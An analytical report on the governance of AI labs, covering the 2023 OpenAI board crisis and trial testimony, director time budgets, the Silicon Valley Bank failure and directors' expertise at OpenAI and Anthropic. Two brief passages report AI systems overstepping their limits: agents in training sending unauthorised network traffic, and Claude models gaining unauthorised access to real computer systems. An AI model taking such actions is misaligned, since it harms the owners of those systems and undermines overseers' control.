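Altman disagreed when Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them, The Mendocino Voice reported. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, adding that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He also confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’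 OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), though he has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake.

The trial did not resolve Musk's allegations. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only questions about the deadline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

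### How the directors built their case

Much of the board's evidence came through Sutskever. At the request of the outside directors, probably made by D'Angelo, he compiled a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

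Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had checked little of the memo. It repeated a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, but he had not asked Lightcap about it. He did not speak to other people named in the memo either, because it "didn't occur" to him. The memo suggested that readers talk to certain colleagues, but he could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so.

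Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, said that if this was true, a nonprofit board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever, whose memo dealt with the same episode, admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through OpenAI's deployment safety board, the internal body responsible for such reviews. He had thought he knew at the time, based on second-hand accounts, and said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

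Ilya Sutskever's criticism of the board's preparation is more credible because he voted with the majority. He called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". But he was hardly a neutral witness, since he had founded a competing company after the vote, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

### What WilmerHale found, and what OpenAI kept private

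Taylor and Summers oversaw the promised review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people between December 2023 and March 2024. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

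WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes. This finding and Toner's complaint about safety processes can both be true, because a director may have no particular worry about a product and still conclude that the chief executive's reports about its safety are unreliable.

OpenAI did not release the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The summary gives no examples of what Altman told the directors and doesn't explain why they stopped trusting him. Outsiders can't check whether the directors were right to distrust him, or whether the conclusion "did not mandate removal" was a close call. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence,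 but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

### Too few directors, with too little experience?

The board's small size helps explain why the firing happened at all. On a board of six, Sutskever and the three outsiders were enough to remove Altman. The board was larger when, according to the New York Times report that Willison summarises, a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic in 2021 went to it with colleagues to try to push Altman out, and failed.

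The board's size does less to explain why the firing failed. With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained. When Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still have outvoted him three to one, but they chose to negotiate.

The board also had too few people for the work. Over one weekend, four directors had to explain themselves to staff, reassure Microsoft, find a chief executive and consider a merger. They faced a full team of executives who wanted Altman back. A board of nine could have divided up this work, but might have struggled more to keep the plan secret beforehand.

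Inexperience explains more of the mistakes. The directors had no successor ready who would keep the job and had not prepared an explanation that could win over staff or investors. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. He was defending Microsoft in the same lawsuit, but WilmerHale's findings about the rushed process support his criticism. Even Sutskever, who worked alongside the staff every day, had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

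Still, not every director was inexperienced. D'Angelo ran a company and had been chief technology officer at Facebook. A more experienced board might have hired lawyers to interview witnesses and spent a month lining up a successor, and the firing might then have lasted. It might equally have given Altman a hearing and decided to keep him. We can't tell from the record which would have happened.

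### Too little information?

The directors wanted Altman gone, and acted in secret, because they distrusted what he told them. McCauley and Toner both said the board could not oversee a chief executive whose word it could not rely on. The board had few other sources of information. Some senior executives had complained to directors, The Star reports, but employees approached them warily because they feared what would happen if Altman found out. Sutskever said he had seen McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

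Secrecy then made the shortage worse. The directors could not test the memo's claims without questioning people who might tell Altman. After the firing, when Altman already knew, they could have shown staff the evidence, but the screenshots would probably have identified Murati, who was by then running the company. The directors therefore could not easily persuade others with the evidence they had found convincing.

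But a lack of information doesn't explain why well-informed people supported Altman's return. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, and Sutskever had written the memo. OpenAI said its senior leaders, who included Murati, unanimously asked for Altman to come back. Sutskever testified that he supported the reinstatement to try to keep the company from being destroyed. If his reason was typical, more evidence would have changed few minds that weekend, because the argument was no longer about whether Altman had been honest.

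### Legal power without support

The board could fire the chief executive but could not make anyone stay and work for his successor, which best explains the reversal. OpenAI's value lay largely in its researchers and engineers, who were free to leave, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. If they had gone, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company that had lost much of its staff. Those staff would have continued building the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them.

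Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. In principle she had a point, since a charity created to make AI benefit humanity shouldn't preserve a company that has become harmful. But her argument holds only if closing the company would stop the harm, and Microsoft's offer made that unlikely.

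The staff's reasons for signing the letter are harder to establish. The Star links the letter to the lack of a clear explanation from the board. Loyalty to Altman must have motivated many of them, and employees stood to lose money from the planned share sale if OpenAI collapsed. Colleagues who signed publicly may also have put pressure on those who hesitated. A board can prepare a better explanation, but it can do little about employees who stand to make a lot of money if the chief executive stays.

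Nobody tested the employees' threat to quit. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and some of the 770 who signed would surely have stayed. But the directors would have had to guess how many, and a wrong guess could have destroyed the company.

Seeking support in advance would also have been risky. If the directors had sounded out Microsoft or the senior executives before the vote, they would have learned how much opposition to expect, but Altman would probably have learned of the plan. He had already tried to remove one of them. With Sutskever's vote, the directors had a four-to-two majority, so Altman needed to win back only one of them to tie the vote and keep his job.

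Staff and investors did not get everything they wanted either. Altman pressed for a statement absolving him of wrongdoing, according to The Star, but the directors refused. They secured the outside review and pushed to keep D'Angelo on the new board, partly so that someone there would remember what had happened. They could bargain for these terms because only they had the legal power to appoint the new directors, so Altman's side needed their agreement to end the crisis.

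## Can a part-time board keep up with a company that grows this fast?

In November 2023, four part-time directors tried to manage a crisis at OpenAI, which had about 770 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown much larger since then, but their boards are still small.

### The companies and their boards since 2023

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating expenses rose by about two-thirds that quarter. OpenAI has grown more slowly. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*).

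The annual revenue rates in the table are the latest quarterly revenue multiplied by four, except for 2023, where they are rough figures that the companies' executives gave later. The 2026 staff figure for Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: annual rate of revenue | About $0.1 billion | $68 billion (third quarter) |
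| Anthropic: staff | Fewer than 200 (mid-year) | About 5,300 (September) |
| Anthropic: board seats | Five | Seven, one of them empty in October |
| OpenAI: annual rate of revenue | About $2 billion | $27 billion (second quarter) |
| OpenAI: staff | About 770 (November) | Several thousand |
| OpenAI: directors | Nine in January, three after the November crisis | Nine on the company's board |

OpenAI's company board is the same size as the board OpenAI had at the start of 2023. Anthropic has added two seats while its revenue has grown several hundredfold.

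Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though the company later gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030.

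Models come out faster too. Anthropic's main releases in 2023 were Claude, Claude 2 and the Claude 2.1 update. Mowshowitz mentions four from 2026 in passing (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable), and these are not a full list.

*Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Jones, 2025) reports that most listed American companies have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) gives an average of 12 directors at the largest companies and 8.8 at the smallest. OpenAI's board of nine is therefore an ordinary size, while Anthropic's board of seven would be small even for a small listed company.

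Revenue growth, however, overstates how much a board's workload has grown. A contract ten times as large isn't ten times as hard to understand, and selling ten times as much of the same product doesn't give directors ten times as much to read. Staff numbers are probably a better guide, and Anthropic's have grown more than 25-fold since mid-2023.

### How growth outruns a board

As a company grows, its board papers get longer but the meetings don't, so managers have to leave more out. Imagine a company of 200 people where 20 problems each quarter deserve a director's attention, and the agenda has room for ten. If the company grows to 5,000 people and has 500 such problems, the same agenda covers 2% of them instead of half. Even if nobody hides anything, the directors depend much more on the judgement of whoever writes the agenda.

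Some problems never reach the people who write the board's agenda. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 from AI agents that the company was training and testing, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Managers could not have told directors about that significance in June because they did not yet know about it themselves.

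Growth also changes the effect of rules that nobody has rewritten. Suppose a lab's managers need board approval for any contract worth more than 1% of annual revenue. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, that rule would have sent every contract above $56 million to the board. A year later, it would have let managers sign contracts of up to $680 million without approval. A fixed limit of $56 million would instead send the board too many routine purchases.

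The most serious problem is that, between board meetings, a company can make decisions it can't reverse. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, or up to about $140 billion a quarter. Directors can hold extra meetings, and Anthropic's may well have done so, but delay is expensive. The company attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to computing power bought on short-term contracts, which Nolan reports costs "significantly more" than power bought for several years. If directors take another month to study a long-term contract, the company pays those higher prices for another month.

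### A time budget

Independent directors of listed American companies spend a little over 300 hours a year on the job, up from under 250 a decade ago, according to Sikora. Spencer Stuart, a recruitment firm for executives and directors, found averages of 321 hours at public companies and 150 at private ones, though only 95 directors supplied those figures. Spencer Stuart (2024) put the averages at 242 and 148.

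In October 2026, Anthropic had four directors who did not work for the company. If each spent 300 hours a year on the role, their total would be 1,200 hours, or about 60% of one full-time job. Anthropic's staff work around 10.6 million hours a year if each works 2,000, which is about 8,800 hours for every hour the outside directors spend.

Much of that time goes on routine matters such as the accounts, executives' pay and travel to meetings. In Spencer Stuart's undated survey, 43% of the public-company directors who answered the question spent at least six hours a month, or 72 hours a year, on audit committee work alone. If routine work takes 150 hours, 150 are left for major decisions.

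The number of major decisions is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't publish a list. A plausible year might include:

- eight model releases
- ten large computing contracts
- four decisions on raising money, including the stock market listing
- four changes to safety policy
- four serious incidents
- three senior appointments
- three disputes with governments

With 150 hours for 36 decisions, each director would have about 4.2 hours per decision to read, ask questions, discuss and vote.

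At Harrow, the imaginary lab from the first section, the flaw in the safety report was on page 140 of 200. A director who reads technical material at two minutes a page for the full 4.2 hours would stop at page 125.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, routine work always takes 150 hours.

| Director | Hours a year | Hours left for major decisions | Number of decisions | Hours for each |
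|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at a listed company | 300 | 150 | 36 | 4.2 |
| Average in Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey | 242 | 92 | 36 | 2.6 |
| Also runs another large company | 200 | 50 | 36 | 1.4 |
| Gives 60 eight-hour days | 480 | 330 | 36 | 9.2 |
| Average hours, but fewer decisions | 300 | 150 | 12 | 12.5 |

Anthropic was private for most of 2026, so its directors may have spent less time on it than any of these rows assume. If they spent the private-company average of about 150 hours, routine work on this scale would have left them no time for anything else. That work was probably lighter before the listing, because directors of private companies report spending less time on committees. But preparing to sell shares to the public must have added a lot of work.

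The directors could also work more. Those at Anthropic may already give far more than 300 hours, since a board seat at a frontier lab is more interesting than most, but there is no public record of their hours. Sikora points out that this has a practical limit, because a director who spends too much time at a company starts to raise questions about independence.

### Directors who run other companies

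The table's figure of 200 hours a year for a director who runs another company is also an assumption. It is near the low end of the range in Egon Zehnder's *Time Commitment*, where most people surveyed estimated that a directorship takes 20 to 40 days a year, or 160 to 320 hours. A director who gives 200 hours spends a third less time than the average director but has two-thirds less time for major decisions, because the routine work takes just as many hours.

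Several directors at the labs are in this position, including Narasimhan at Anthropic and Vélez, Vince and D'Angelo at OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an AI company he co-founded. Chairing a board takes more time than sitting on one, and most of Egon Zehnder's respondents said it takes 40 to 60 days a year.

One busy director only modestly reduces the time Anthropic's outside directors have for major decisions. If Narasimhan gives 200 hours instead of 300 and the other three give 300 each, that time falls from 600 hours to 500. If all four gave 200 hours each, it would fall to 200.

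Experience makes up for some of a director's limited time. A director who has negotiated billion-dollar contracts as a chief executive can find a weak clause faster, and knows which questions managers prefer to avoid. Experience helps less with a safety report on an AI model, because few people outside the field have done anything comparable.

Averages also don't show the worst case, which is an emergency at both companies in the same week. If a lab's director is also the chief executive of a bank, a sharp fall in the stock market could threaten the lab's plans to raise money while keeping that director busy at the bank, just when the lab needed financial advice.

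### How startup boards usually mature

Boards normally change as companies grow. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (2025), Ewens and Malenko traced the boards of 7,780 venture-backed American startups between 2002 and 2017. They combined regulatory filings with a commercial database and classified many directors by hand, because existing databases often missed executives and independent directors.

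Over a startup's life, the average board had 4.5 members, made up of about two investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors. After the first round of financing, founders and other executives held a majority at 47% of companies, the most common arrangement. By the fourth round, investors held a majority at 62%. Between those rounds, many boards had no majority on either side. A typical board at that stage had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who cast the deciding vote when the executives and investors disagreed.

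Ewens and Malenko argue that the independent director's role changes too. Early on, it is mainly to mediate between founders and investors. As evidence, they found that companies were more likely to have an independent director with the deciding vote when their investors had a record of replacing chief executives. Later, and especially before a stock market listing, companies add independent directors who have held several executive jobs and sat on public companies' boards, and whose role is more to advise.

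Anthropic followed only part of this pattern. It added experienced executives such as Narasimhan before it listed, but its investors never took over the board. The usual theory is that founders give up control because they need money, but bargaining power also matters. Ewens and Malenko found that investors controlled 60% of boards after the second funding round among startups first financed in 2003, and only about 25% among those first financed in 2013, as money for startups became more plentiful. Few companies have ever needed as much money as Anthropic, but investors were competing to fund it, so they were in a weak position to demand seats.

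At most startups, growth brings in directors who have a large financial stake and a reason to watch managers closely, but at Anthropic, directors chosen by the Trust hold most of the seats. They may care more about safety than an investor would, but they have less money at risk if they pay too little attention.

The study measures who controlled the boards and doesn't test how well they oversaw a growing business. Its data also end before any AI lab was close to its present size.

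### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 left an unusually full record of a board that didn't keep up. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review that April. One chapter, *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, reports that the bank's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the industry. Technology startups were raising a lot of money and depositing it there. About 94% of the deposits were uninsured, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds.

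When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the startups began to withdraw cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

The bank's growth "far outpaced the abilities of its board of directors and senior management", according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The board lacked experience of large banks. In May 2022, supervisors told the bank that its board's oversight of risk was inadequate, its risk management programme was ineffective, and its internal audit team didn't challenge managers enough or report to directors in time.

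The directors also had too little information. Managers' updates did not properly highlight the bank's difficulty in raising cash until November 2022, four months before it failed (Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*). When the bank breached one of its own limits on interest-rate risk in April 2022, managers changed the assumptions in their model instead of reducing the risk. One director told supervisors that year that controls always lag growth. This is often true, but a director who accepts it has less reason to ask for slower growth.

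The bank failed even though its risk committee met 18 times in 2022, more than twice as often as the year before, according to Legal Dive's report on the bank's filings. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

The supervisors fell behind as well. They cut their scheduled hours at the bank by over 40% between 2017 and 2020 while it grew rapidly, and they rated its management satisfactory through 2021. A larger team took over in 2021 and found serious weaknesses, but was reluctant to downgrade a bank that had just received a good rating and was still profitable. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

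The Federal Reserve had some interest in blaming the directors, but its review also criticises its own staff at length. Its inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) similarly concluded that the bank's managers "emphasized growth" without building the necessary controls. However, the Federal Reserve warns that it is hard to divide the blame among several causes after a single event. Many companies grow fast under inexperienced boards and survive, and Silicon Valley Bank might have too if it had had fewer uninsured deposits or if interest rates had been steadier.

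The comparison with AI labs is still uncomfortable. The bank took three years to nearly quadruple its assets, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year. The bank also had outside examiners who could order changes, and who told the directors what was wrong ten months before the collapse. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI labs, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

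### Overseeing systems instead of decisions

A good objection to the time budget is that directors shouldn't be making 36 decisions at all. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's board to oversee the bank and leave the daily decisions to its managers. Similarly, an airline's directors make sure that the airline has qualified pilots, a maintenance schedule and someone with the authority to ground a plane, but they don't approve each flight.

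On this view, a lab's board would decide once which tests a model must pass before release, who can grant an exception, and which results must go straight to the directors. It would then spend its time checking that the system works. If this reduced the list from 36 decisions to 12 reviews and exceptions, each director would have 12.5 hours for each, enough to read Harrow's whole report with almost six hours left over. Sikora similarly concludes that boards of listed companies should improve their agendas, reports and committees, since they can't add many seats or hours.

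A board can delegate most of what a lab does. It doesn't need to approve pricing tests, for example, even when one embarrasses the company. In April 2026, some users found that Anthropic's coding tool was no longer part of its $20-a-month plan, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Anthropic's customers were already complaining, and after a backlash the company said the change was a limited test.

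The objection is right that adding hours or seats won't fix a badly organised board. But Silicon Valley Bank had the systems this approach relies on, including risk limits, an internal audit team and a risk committee. It also spent a year on a programme to bring its risk management up to the standard for large banks. The directors, the managers and the chief risk officer didn't notice that the programme wasn't working until supervisors began to find problems in late 2021. Directors who delegate need fewer hours, but they need to be better at judging whether a system is working.

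Some decisions are also hard to delegate. A board can set rules for the kinds of model it has seen before, but those rules may not cover the first model with a dangerous new ability. A computing contract that commits the company for years deserves the directors' own attention, because they can't correct a mistake at the next meeting. There may be only five or six such decisions a year, and a part-time board could study that many properly if managers raised them early enough.

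The systems also go out of date. A board can reasonably check a company's controls once a year if the company grows by 5% a year. Anthropic had about twelve times as much revenue in September 2026 as in September 2025, so if its directors had done their annual check in September 2025, they would have examined a much smaller company.

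## What do the directors know, and how has turnover changed it?

Directors who leave most decisions to managers still have to judge whether the company's controls work, so they need some knowledge of what those controls are for. Most directors at OpenAI and Anthropic have run or financed large organisations, but very few have done technical work on AI.

### The members in December 2026

Eleven people sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, unless someone has left without an announcement. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) profiles the eight who were serving in June:

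- Bret Taylor, the chair, was co-chief executive of Salesforce and runs the AI company Sierra.
- Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora and was Facebook's chief technology officer.
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, an oncologist, led the development of the first gene-targeted cancer drugs at Genentech and later ran the Gates Foundation.
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency.
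- Adebayo Ogunlesi spent over two decades at the bank Credit Suisse and founded an infrastructure investment firm.
- Nicole Seligman, a litigator, was general counsel of Sony when hackers broke into its film studio in 2014.
- Zico Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

Three more have joined since. David Vélez founded Nubank, which has more than 135 million customers. Robin Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as treasurer and chief risk officer, before becoming chief executive of BNY, according to *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards* (Tarre, 2026). Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, and has tested frontier models for the US government. All except Kolter and Christiano also vote on the company's board.

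Anthropic had six directors in October 2026. Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Daniela Amodei managed OpenAI's safety and policy teams. Yasmin Razavi works at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm. Reed Hastings ran Netflix for over 25 years and has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. Chris Liddell ran a large forestry company in New Zealand, then was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and later a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Vas Narasimhan, a physician, is chief executive of Novartis.

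The Trust has four members. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks. Christopher Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating and was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024.

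### Counting their skills

The tables below use these criteria:

- **AI research or safety:** has done technical research on AI systems or on making them safe
- **Security:** has held a senior job in national security, intelligence or computer security
- **Finance and audit:** has been a chief financial officer, treasurer or chief risk officer, or has had a career in banking, investment or central banking
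- **Regulated industry:** has helped run a drug company, a licensed bank or a regulator of either
- **Large organisation:** has been chief executive, president or the equivalent at an organisation with at least 1,000 staff
- **Law and public policy:** has held a senior full-time job in law, government or a policy organisation

A question mark shows a doubtful case.

| | AI | Security | Finance | Regulated industry | Large organisation | Law and policy |
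|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | | |
| Taylor | ? | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Altman | ? | – | ? | – | Yes | – |
| D'Angelo | ? | – | – | – | – | – |
| Desmond-Hellmann | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Nakasone | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Ogunlesi | – | – | Yes | ? | – | – |
| Seligman | – | – | – | – | ? | Yes |
| Vélez | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Vince | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
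| Kolter (observer at the company) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Christiano (observer at the company) | Yes | ? | – | – | – | ? |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Daniela Amodei | ? | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Razavi | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Hastings | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Liddell | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Narasimhan | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
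| **The Trust** | | | | | | |
| Shah | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Fontaine | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Bernanke | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stubbs | ? | ? | – | – | – | – |

The next table shows the number of clear cases in each column, with doubtful ones in brackets. Everyone on OpenAI's company board also sits on the Foundation's, so the total counts each person once.

| | AI | Security | Finance | Regulated industry | Large organisation | Law and policy |
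|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (11) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) | 6 (1) | 2 (1) |
| OpenAI's company board (9) | 0 (3) | 1 (0) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) | 6 (1) | 2 (0) |
| Anthropic's board (6) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | 1 (0) | 5 (0) | 1 (0) |
| The Trust (4) | 0 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) |
| Everyone (21) | 3 (5) | 2 (2) | 6 (1) | 5 (1) | 13 (1) | 5 (1) |

Some doubts outside the AI column are minor. Ogunlesi made deals at a regulated bank, which is different from answering to its regulators. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, but has not worked full-time in security.

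The finance column includes both people who make deals and people who check the books. Only Liddell and Vince have run the financial or risk controls of a large company. Nobody on Anthropic's board has had a career in security, although the company reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

### What counts as AI expertise?

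Three of the 21 people have done technical research on AI: Kolter, Christiano and Dario Amodei. Four others have managed AI companies or products: Altman, Taylor, Daniela Amodei and D'Angelo, whose company Quora makes an app for using chatbots.

If advising on AI also counts, Stubbs is the eighth. He was senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences until October 2026, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he helped the faculty get access to leading models and write guidance on using them. An even looser definition could include Vince, who has increased BNY's investment in AI, and probably most of the other chief executives. A company that wants to describe its board as expert in AI can therefore choose a definition that its directors meet.

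Under the strict definition, OpenAI has two AI researchers, and they are the two people without a vote on the company's board, so no AI researcher votes when it decides on a computing contract or a budget for safety research. Both do vote on the Foundation's board and sit on its Safety and Security Committee with D'Angelo and Nakasone, so OpenAI has placed them where they can oversee safety.

The only AI researcher on Anthropic's board is the chief executive, whom the board supervises. None of the four outside directors has done technical work on AI, nor have any of the trustees who choose most of them.

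### OpenAI's rebuilt board

The deal that ended the 2023 crisis removed Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy. Their replacements, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, knew much more about running companies and governments. OpenAI then had no AI researcher on its board for almost nine months, during which it released a major model, GPT-4o.

In March 2024 Altman returned to the board and three outsiders joined: Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Nakasone, who had experience in security, joined that June. Kolter joined in August and restored some of the technical knowledge the board had lost when Sutskever left. Ogunlesi joined in January 2025. Simo later gave up her seat to become an OpenAI executive, so the board lost one of its few outsiders with experience running a consumer technology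 company.

Summers left in November 2025, after a congressional committee published his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people, he had been Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton and later directed Barack Obama's National Economic Council. Nobody with similar experience of economic policy has replaced him. Vélez and Vince, who joined eight months later, know a lot about banking, but running a bank doesn't teach someone how automation might affect a country's workers.

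Christiano's arrival in September 2026 doubled the number of AI researchers among the directors. He also disagrees openly with the company about how well AI risk is being managed. When he joined, he wrote that AI progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He thought he could help if OpenAI rose to the challenge, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had promised in October 2025 that within a year a second Foundation director would stop voting on the company's board and become an observer. It seems to have met this promise by adding Christiano rather than by making an existing director an observer.

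### Anthropic's board since 2024

Two outside directors have left Anthropic's board since the start of 2024, and both took relevant knowledge with them. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had spent years thinking about the risks of AI, stepped down in May 2024. Around the same time, the Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software engineer who had co-founded the data software company Confluent and knew how to build products for businesses. Anthropic valued his experience of building technology companies and his knowledge of data infrastructure.

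Hastings joined in May 2025, Liddell in February 2026 and Narasimhan in April. They brought experience with public companies, government and drug regulators, at a much larger scale. Kreps left in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops. He was probably the outside director best able to follow a technical discussion, though he wasn't an AI researcher. Of the three newer directors, only Hastings has a comparable background in software engineering. He started as a programmer but has spent most of his career as an executive.

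### Has the Trust moved away from AI safety?

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The company's 2023 description was similar and also listed AI safety first. Mowshowitz disputes the claim of AI safety expertise. The table shows how the membership changed.

| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees afterwards |
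|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neil "Buddy" Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zachary Robinson, Jason Matheny, Paul Christiano | | 5 |
| December 2023 | | Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | | Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
| August 2026 | | Cuéllar | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | | 4 |

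The Trust moved towards security, law and economics, but it never had many AI safety specialists. Of the five founding trustees, only Christiano did technical research on AI safety. Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND and had led a research agency for American intelligence, is a borderline case because he worked on AI policy. The other three ran charities. Counting only technical researchers, the number of AI safety experts fell from one to zero.

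The timing also suggests that security and law experts didn't push out the safety researchers. Christiano left 14 months before Fontaine arrived, to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust then passed up several chances to appoint another AI safety researcher. The new trustees mainly replaced charity executives, as when Cuéllar joined and Bahl and Robinson left.

Turnover has both added and removed expertise. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had also co-led California's working group on frontier AI models (Anthropic, 2026). He stayed for just over six months before joining the company as an executive. The latest appointee, Stubbs, is a scientist.

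The Trust has a reason for choosing people from outside the field. When it appointed Fontaine, Anthropic wrote that AI would "reshape fundamental aspects of human society", from global health to democratic institutions. Choosing directors may also require good judgment about people more than about models. But the trustees also advise Anthropic on the risks of AI, and their lack of AI expertise matters more in that role.

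### Did plans to list bring in finance experts?

Liddell joined Anthropic's board four months before the company confidentially filed its first draft paperwork to go public. He had "played a key role" in taking General Motors public, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). OpenAI announced Vélez and Vince as directors in July 2026, one month after its own confidential filing. Dina connects their appointments to a possible listing.

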